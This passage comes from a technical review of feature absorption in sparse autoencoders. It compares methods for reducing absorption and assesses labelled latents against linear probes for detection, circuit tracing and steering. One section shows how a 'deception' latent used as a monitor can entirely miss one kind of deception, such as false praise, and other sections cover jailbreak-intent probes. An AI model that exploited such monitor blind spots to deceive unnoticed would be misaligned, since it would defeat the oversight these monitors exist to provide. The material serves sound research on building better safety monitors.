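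The evidence that C2R improves on OrtSAE is weaker. Their confidence intervals for absorption overlap in the five-run comparison, and in a separate single run the scores were 0.059 and 0.061. C2R did leave fewer latents that never fire, 0.9% compared with 4.6%. Both methods check for similar latents only within random blocks of the dictionary and only every fifth training step, which keeps the extra computing time to roughly 10%.

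C2R's results depend heavily on the coefficient of its penalty. A coefficient of 1 lowered absorption only from 0.199 to 0.135, while 5 lowered it to 0.059 without harming reconstruction. A coefficient of 10 lowered absorption further but made reconstruction worse. Anyone applying C2R to another model would have to tune the coefficient again.

### Trees that tie a child to its parent

None of the designs so far specifies which latent is whose child. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign each latent to a parent latent or to an artificial root, and allow a child to fire only if its parent fires:

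$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if the parent latent fires or } i \text{ belongs to the root,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the latent for "short" is a child of the latent for "starts with S", it can't fire while its parent is inactive. The loss also requires each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activation, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically takes latents that no longer fire and moves them under parents with large reconstruction errors.

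The gate only requires the parent's latent to be above zero, so partial absorption is still possible. The gate can also lower the parent's precision, because the parent has to fire on every input where the child is useful. In one of Cao and colleagues' own dictionaries, a latent that fires mainly on time expressions such as "weekdays" and "morning" also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", and one of its children tracks these political words. A labeller who raises the activation cut-off to exclude the weak firings may bring back the missed cases that the gate was meant to prevent.

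Cao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with an L0 of 32 to 80. They report much less absorption than with TopK and about as much as with Matryoshka SAEs, as well as better reconstruction than either. The main drawback was that more latents never fired. However, GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, far below the two billion at which the first-letter test becomes reliable. They also tested a matching-pursuit SAE, which chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left out. It had the best reconstruction but clearly more absorption than TopK, so a method meant for hierarchical features doesn't necessarily reduce absorption.

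### Graphs for concepts with several parents

A tree gives each latent one parent, but "short" is both a word starting with S and an adjective of size. If its latent belongs to the size adjectives, the gate does nothing to stop it from absorbing the first letter. Shen and colleagues allow several parents in their adaptive graph SAE. For every latent, the method compares whole sets of possible parents, including the empty set, and accepts a set only if it meets these conditions:

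- The parents usually all fire when the child does.
- Together, they reproduce much of what the child adds to the reconstruction, and do so better than competing sets.
- The child still improves the reconstruction when all its parents are present.

The method then uses the graph to undo absorption. With a single parent, it splits the child's decoder direction into $d_c = \delta d_p + r_c$, where $r_c$ is the part specific to the child, and reassigns the shared part:

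$$z_c d_c + z_p d_p = z_c r_c + (z_p + \delta z_c)\,d_p.$$

The reconstruction stays the same, but the parent's activation rises by $\delta z_c$. In the fully absorbed toy model, $z_p$ is 0, $z_c$ is 1.41 and $\delta$ is 0.71, so the parent's latent would now fire at 1, as it should. The method then trains further, builds a new graph from the changed dictionary, and repeats the process until the dictionary and graph stabilize.

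Shen and colleagues tested the correction separately by applying it once to a finished SAE. The absorption score fell from 42% to 28%, while L0 and the variance explained hardly changed. This is unusually direct evidence, because the dictionary, the model and the test were the same before and after. But the score fell by only a third, and the first condition may be part of the reason. If absorption is complete, the parent never fires with the child, so the method wouldn't recognise the pair.

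The complete method produced a dictionary of 30,720 latents for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. About 65% of the latents had neither parents nor children, and 5% had several parents. The dictionary's absorption score was 9.2%, compared with 51.4% for a standard SAE and 12.7% for a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE is the better comparison for judging what the graph adds, because it and the graph method both used dictionaries with four nested scales.

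### Comparing the scores

The absorption scores below come from Gemma 2 2B, with reconstruction quality in brackets. In the first and last columns, reconstruction quality is the share of variance explained, and in the middle column it is the score based on the model's output. Scores can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the columns differ in width, L0, layer and training text.

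| Design | *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, L0 of 40 | Jin and colleagues, L0 of 100 | Shen and colleagues, L0 of about 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BatchTopK | 0.49 (0.72) | 0.19 (0.962) | 0.51 (0.668) |
| Matryoshka | 0.05 (0.70) | 0.04 (0.960) | 0.13 (0.680) |
| OrtSAE | – | 0.08 (0.962) | – |
| C2R | – | 0.07 (0.963) | – |
| HSAE, another tree design | – | – | 0.10 (0.665) |
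| Adaptive graph | – | – | 0.09 (0.670) |
| Tree SAE | – | – | 0.05 (0.663), not comparable: L0 of 41 |

The standard SAE's score ranges from 0.19 to 0.51, and C2R had an easier starting point than the adaptive graph, so their scores of 0.07 and 0.09 don't show which is better. Tree SAE's lower L0 was more likely a handicap on absorption than the advantage Shen and colleagues suggest, because earlier measurements found more absorption at lower L0. Its result may therefore be better than it looks. But low absorption doesn't guarantee that the hierarchy makes sense. When Shen and colleagues tested whether parent-child relations were stable, non-redundant and meaningful, only 19% of Tree SAE's relations passed all three tests, compared with 70% of the adaptive graph's.

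Matryoshka SAEs have the strongest evidence for reducing absorption. Two teams with competing methods trained their own Matryoshka SAEs and found about 80% and 75% less absorption than in a standard SAE, compared with 90% in the original experiment. These results count for more than a method's first report because researchers who propose a new method have little reason to make an older one look good. OrtSAE's scores here also come from a competing team, while the scores for C2R and the adaptive graph come only from the researchers who proposed them.

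All these scores come from first-letter tasks, and they measure directions rather than missed cases, so small chance overlaps with the probe direction can inflate them. OrtSAE and C2R push decoder directions apart, which may also reduce these overlaps. Part of their improvement could therefore come from smaller overlaps, with the main latents missing as many S-words as before. Measuring the main latents' recall on the same tokens would show whether this happened. The correction in the adaptive graph SAE is somewhat less open to this objection, because Shen and colleagues also report the stricter figure for full absorption, which fell from 39% to 28%.

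A score close to zero is hard to interpret too. On Qwen3 8B, even the standard SAE scored only 0.007, and all four designs needed the same average number of latents per letter. Absorption may be rare in that layer, or the first-letter test may not work well there. Either way, these results don't show how the methods rank.

Other scores can mislead when a method optimises them directly or when they don't measure reconstruction. OrtSAE and C2R both greatly reduce the average similarity between neighbouring latents, but they penalise almost exactly that. In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, removing the similarity factor from C2R produced latents that were easy to describe but represented much less of what the model uses. Their interpretability score was 0.99, the highest of any version, but reconstruction quality fell from 0.96 to 0.84.

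Nesting also does best on a test that doesn't use first letters, which involves removing gender from a profession classifier. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.117, C2R 0.105, OrtSAE 0.086 and BatchTopK 0.035. This agrees with the original Matryoshka results, but the test measures whether ablation can isolate a concept, not whether one latent fires on every case of it.

For a general label such as "starts with S", a Matryoshka SAE is currently the most reasonable choice if one exists for the model and layer. The labeller should look for the main latent in the early groups first. In one Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token were among the first 2,304, so most of the general concepts are probably there. If the best candidate is in the last group, its children may be in that group too, and the labeller should test the most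 common children individually.

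## Using a labelled feature to detect, trace or change behaviour

Even a Matryoshka SAE leaves some missed cases, and how much harm they do depends on what someone uses the latent for.

### What a silent latent is worth to a detector

Suppose an operator monitors a model with a latent labelled "deception". Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are deceptive, $r$ the latent's recall, and $f$ the share of honest answers on which it fires by mistake. If the latent stays silent on an answer, the chance that the answer is deceptive anyway is

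$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, $r$ at 90% and $f$ at 1%, this comes to about 0.1%, so the operator's estimate of the chance of deception falls tenfold when the latent is silent. If recall is 50%, the estimate falls only by half, to about 0.5%.

The formula gives every deceptive answer the same chance of being missed, which is wrong if absorption causes the misses. If the 10% of missed answers are scattered at random, a model that deceives five times has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of going undetected. But if the missed answers are all of one kind, such as false praise for a user's work, because a more specific latent fires on those instead, a model that deceives only in this way is never detected. The labelled latent not firing is then no evidence that the model isn't deceiving in this way.

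### Latents compared with ordinary probes

A linear probe trained on examples of the behaviour is the obvious alternative to a labelled latent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting the phrase "living room" to deciding whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and read the activation at the last token of each text. They trained the latent-based probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and the ordinary probes on the whole activation vector.

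They expected latents to help most where an ordinary probe has trouble learning, so they also tested four difficult conditions:

- very few training examples, down to two
- classes of very unequal size
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test texts of a different kind from the training texts.

On average, the latent-based probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition, including the standard one with plenty of clean data, but they did better on some individual tasks. To test whether this would help in practice, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first without the latent-based probes and then with them. Under standard conditions, a latent-based probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes made the average result on the test data slightly worse.

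Reading only the last token might put latents at a disadvantage. When the researchers used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, the share of tasks on which latents outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

A latent's label can be misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms", which separated English texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on English and did not activate at all on French. Tests in English alone would have missed this. The label may only have needed to say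 "the English phrase", or another latent may represent the concept in French, but they didn't look for one.

### How much of the shortfall comes from absorption

They didn't test absorption as a cause on the other tasks either, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Absorption grows with dictionary width, yet width made little difference to the results. Newer designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, brought at most a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant. Both findings suggest that absorption isn't the main problem, but dictionaries with a higher L0, which absorb less, did better.

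The researchers' method of choosing latents may also have left out absorbing latents. Suppose a main latent fires at strength 1 on 80% of the positive texts, and an absorbing latent fires at strength 5 on another 1%. If neither fires on negative texts, the differences between their average activations on positive and negative texts are 0.8 and 0.05. The absorbing latent would probably not make the top 16, so its cases would still be missed.

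A dictionary may also lack the concept. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, giving each SAE one latent per feature. When some features were much more common than others, two widely used designs explained 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the feature directions, nearly all of them common ones. Other designs in the same experiments found up to 43%. As Shi and colleagues point out, these features had no hierarchy, so absorption can't explain why the SAEs missed so many.

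Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar negative result in 2025 on a task closer to safety monitoring, recognising prompts in which the user intends harm. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for a word count. The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

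The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. No single latent was enough to fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but was noticeably worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction. On the new prompts, this probe scored 0.048 lower than the probe on the original activations, and 0.039 lower after the extra training on chat data. Absorption probably did not cause this loss, because in its ideal form it leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but it could partly explain why single latents did so badly.

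The team offers four other explanations for the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or lack some of them. It may also represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the real ones. The team suspects a mixture of these causes but doesn't separate their effects. The paper mentions absorption only as a known flaw of SAEs, so neither study allows an estimate of how much of the shortfall absorption causes.

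Not everyone accepts these comparisons as a test of SAEs. Marks, who used SAEs to remove unwanted concepts from classifiers, argues that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not beat an ordinary probe. One reason, given in a comment under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by two of the researchers behind the 113-task study, is that a property such as logical entailment may depend on many features, and a probe limited to a few latents can't combine them all. This is a fair defence of SAEs as descriptions of a model, but it doesn't help an operator who needs to catch harmful requests. For anyone who already has labelled examples of a behaviour, a linear probe is the better first choice. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat latent-based ones at detecting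 deceptive behaviour.

### Tracing how the model reaches an answer

Researchers also use latents to trace circuits, which are sets of internal parts that together produce some behaviour. They often draw a circuit as a graph, with latents as nodes and their effects on one another as arrows. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption could mean these graphs need far more latents than expected. They argue this from how absorption works and didn't measure it on actual circuits.

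When a model names the first letter of "sun", the graph might run from the word to a latent for "starts with S" and then to the answer. For "short", the "starts with S" latent does not activate, and the arrow to the answer comes from the latent for "short". Someone who sees only the second graph might conclude that the model has memorised the first letter of "short". The ablations suggest it has not, because the answer for "short" depended on a direction that S-words share.

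The problem gets worse when researchers combine many prompts into one graph. Suppose there are 1,000 S-words, the main latent fires on 800 of them, and each of the other 200 has its own absorbing latent. A complete graph then needs 201 latents for what the model may treat as one concept. Graphs this large are hard to read, so people prune them. If ablating an absorbing latent lowers the model's score for the right letter by 6 on its own word and has no effect on the other 999, its average effect is 0.006. The main latent, with the same effect on 800 words, averages 4.8. Almost any reasonable cut-off keeps the main latent and drops the other 200, which makes the graph easier to read but wrong for a fifth of the words.

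The researcher can ablate every latent outside the graph, check each prompt separately, and count the prompts on which the model still answers correctly. An average over all prompts could hide the ones on which it fails.

If a probe has found the concept's direction, the researcher can also divide each latent's contribution into a part along that direction and a remainder, then draw all the parts along the direction as a single node. The "short" latent would contribute to this node, while its other effects, such as those of the word's meaning, would stay separate. But this works only for concepts that someone has already thought to probe for, and people often trace circuits to find concepts they didn't expect.

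### Changing what the model does

Chanin and colleagues tested letter editing by replacing the latent for a token's true first letter with the latent for another letter. Their results show how missed cases might affect an intervention. Edits worked better with narrower dictionaries and best in layers 7 to 9, and success also varied with the pair of letters. Even so, some tokens changed completely while others didn't change at all. The average effect doesn't show this difference, because an edit that halves the probability of the correct letter on average may have weakened the letter a little for every token or removed it from half of them.

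Chanin and colleagues don't say why some tokens resisted. Absorption predicts a particular kind of failure, which the approximate contributions from the "short" example can illustrate. Suppose the edit is meant to turn S into T:

| | "sun" before | "sun" after | "short" before | "short" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the S direction | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Contribution to the T direction | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

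On "short", the edit zeroes a latent that was already at zero, and the absorbing latent still supplies the S. The resulting activation contains both letters at about equal strength. We would therefore expect the edit to work only partly on absorbed tokens, and absorption probably doesn't fully explain a token that doesn't change at all. The worse results with wider dictionaries are consistent with absorption, but those dictionaries' first-letter latents were also poorer classifiers overall, which could have other causes.

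Absorption interferes more with removing a concept than with adding one. It leaves the main latent's decoder direction unchanged, so adding that direction to an activation steers the model as intended even on inputs where the latent doesn't fire. But ablating the latent to suppress a behaviour has no effect on inputs that contain the concept without activating the latent. Testing only on prompts where the latent fires will therefore make the ablation seem completely effective.

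A more thorough way to remove a concept is to project its direction out of the activation, as Chanin and colleagues did for the "short" latent. This works regardless of which latents contributed that direction. It also removes whatever other features contribute along it, so the researcher has to check for side effects.

Editing latents can harm a model's performance as well as miss cases. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying the latents that control refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs. Shi and colleagues summarise a comparison by Wu and others in which SAEs performed worse than simpler ways of steering a model, including prompting and finetuning. Neither finding is evidence of absorption in particular.

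### Repairs that need no retraining

A labeller who finds missed cases can often work around them without training another dictionary. Suppose the labeller has 1,000 cases that fit a label, and the main latent fires on 900. Three absorbing latents account for 60 of the misses, and the other 40 are scattered over many latents that each cover one or two cases. Suppose also that the 60 cases are the only ones of their three kinds. There are two simple repairs:

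| | Cases the label covers | Cases detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent alone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Main latent pooled with the three absorbing latents | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |
| Main latent alone, with a label that excludes the three kinds | 940 | 900 | 96% |

Pooling means counting a detection whenever any of the four latents fires. It lowers precision only slightly if the absorbing latents rarely fire on inputs that don't fit the label. If the main latent has 50 false firings and the other three add 5, precision stays at about 95%. First letters are an easy case because the word "short" always starts with S. A latent for weapons that has absorbed part of "harmful request" would also fire on history essays. If it added 600 false firings, precision would drop to 60%, and the labeller would need a higher cut-off for that latent or a classifier that weighs all four.

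Pooling can't do much about the last 40 cases. The labeller could reach 100% recall on these 1,000 cases by adding every latent that fires on one of the 40, but the next 1,000 would probably include about 40 other misses, scattered over other latents. For the same reason, the labeller should measure the pooled recall of 96% again on cases that weren't used to choose the latents.

Board games offer some evidence on how much information pooled latents can recover, because the correct answers are known. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a chess-playing model in which researchers collected all the latents that were at least 95% precise for a property of the board, and predicted the property whenever any of them fired. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1, against 0.98 for linear probes, so the pooled latents missed some of what the chess model had learned. They clearly carried some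 of it, though, because the score for a model with random weights was only 0.01.

Narrowing a feature's label to "harmful requests, except those about weapons, fraud or self-harm" makes the label accurate but doesn't help the feature detect anything new. People then won't treat an inactive feature as evidence that a request belongs to none of the three excluded kinds, and a separate detector can cover those. Narrowing works only if people can describe the exceptions, so a label that excluded a list of 40 unrelated phrases wouldn't be usable.

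The remaining option is to keep the latent for exploration and train a linear probe for detection. The labeller can train the probe on the cases they have collected, along with examples that don't fit the label. A probe can also miss particular kinds of case, so the labeller should count its misses separately for each kind, as for the latent.

### Finding concepts nobody thought to label

The best argument for using an SAE is that, unlike a linear probe, it doesn't need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already named. Smith and colleagues saw this benefit while preparing their harmful-intent data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped their linear probe too, so their comparison of the probe with the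 SAE somewhat understates what the SAE contributed.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find flaws in two datasets. In a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent fired on many ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation distinguished the two surprisingly well. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

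The researchers later found that they could also reveal both problems with an ordinary probe, for example by running it over millions of tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly. However, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the latents made the work considerably easier, and that the probe method might fail if the misleading pattern were only the second or third most important one.

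Missed cases do little damage in this kind of work. A question-mark latent that missed half of all questions would still have exposed the flaw in the data. Poor labels can do more damage. One latent separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for "Italy" wouldn't have found it.

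Marks thinks the main value of interpretability is in controlling a concept that people can name but can't isolate with labelled data. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions partly from their gender. He and his colleagues identified the gender latents by reading what they responded to, without any gender labels, and then removed them. Marks concedes that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which makes the result less impressive. Any gender information in latents that nobody recognised as gender-related would also stay in the classifier.

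After their results, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour. It seems reasonable to use an SAE for ideas about what to look for, and then a tested probe or group of latents to monitor for it. Both studies used dictionaries for Gemma 2, so the relative usefulness of these methods could change with better dictionaries or newer models.

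### What a report on a labelled feature should state

Suppose a developer's safety audit reports that a latent labelled "deception" stayed inactive throughout a test. Readers can't judge this unless the audit also gives the latent's recall on answers known to be deceptive. Barez and colleagues note a growing demand for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and prove wrong. For a labelled latent, that requires at least the following:

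- **Identity.** The model, layer, dictionary and latent number, together with the activation cut-off, so that others can run the same latent.
- **Label.** The full wording with its known exceptions, and whether it applies to tokens, words or whole passages.
- **Precision and recall.** Both figures, with the number and source of the test inputs and how the testers found them. A recall of 90% on 1,000 randomly sampled cases has a margin of error of about two percentage points.
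- **Recall for each narrower kind of case.** If a kind has only 20 test cases and the latent catches all of them, it could still be missing up to about 14% of that kind.
- **Comparison.** The results of a linear probe trained and tested on the same material, at the same rate of false alarms.
- **Effects of an intervention.** The share of individual cases that changed as intended, including cases on which the latent was silent, and any loss of performance on unrelated tasks.
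- **Use of silence.** Whether any conclusion depends on the latent not firing, and for which kinds of case the measured recall supports it.
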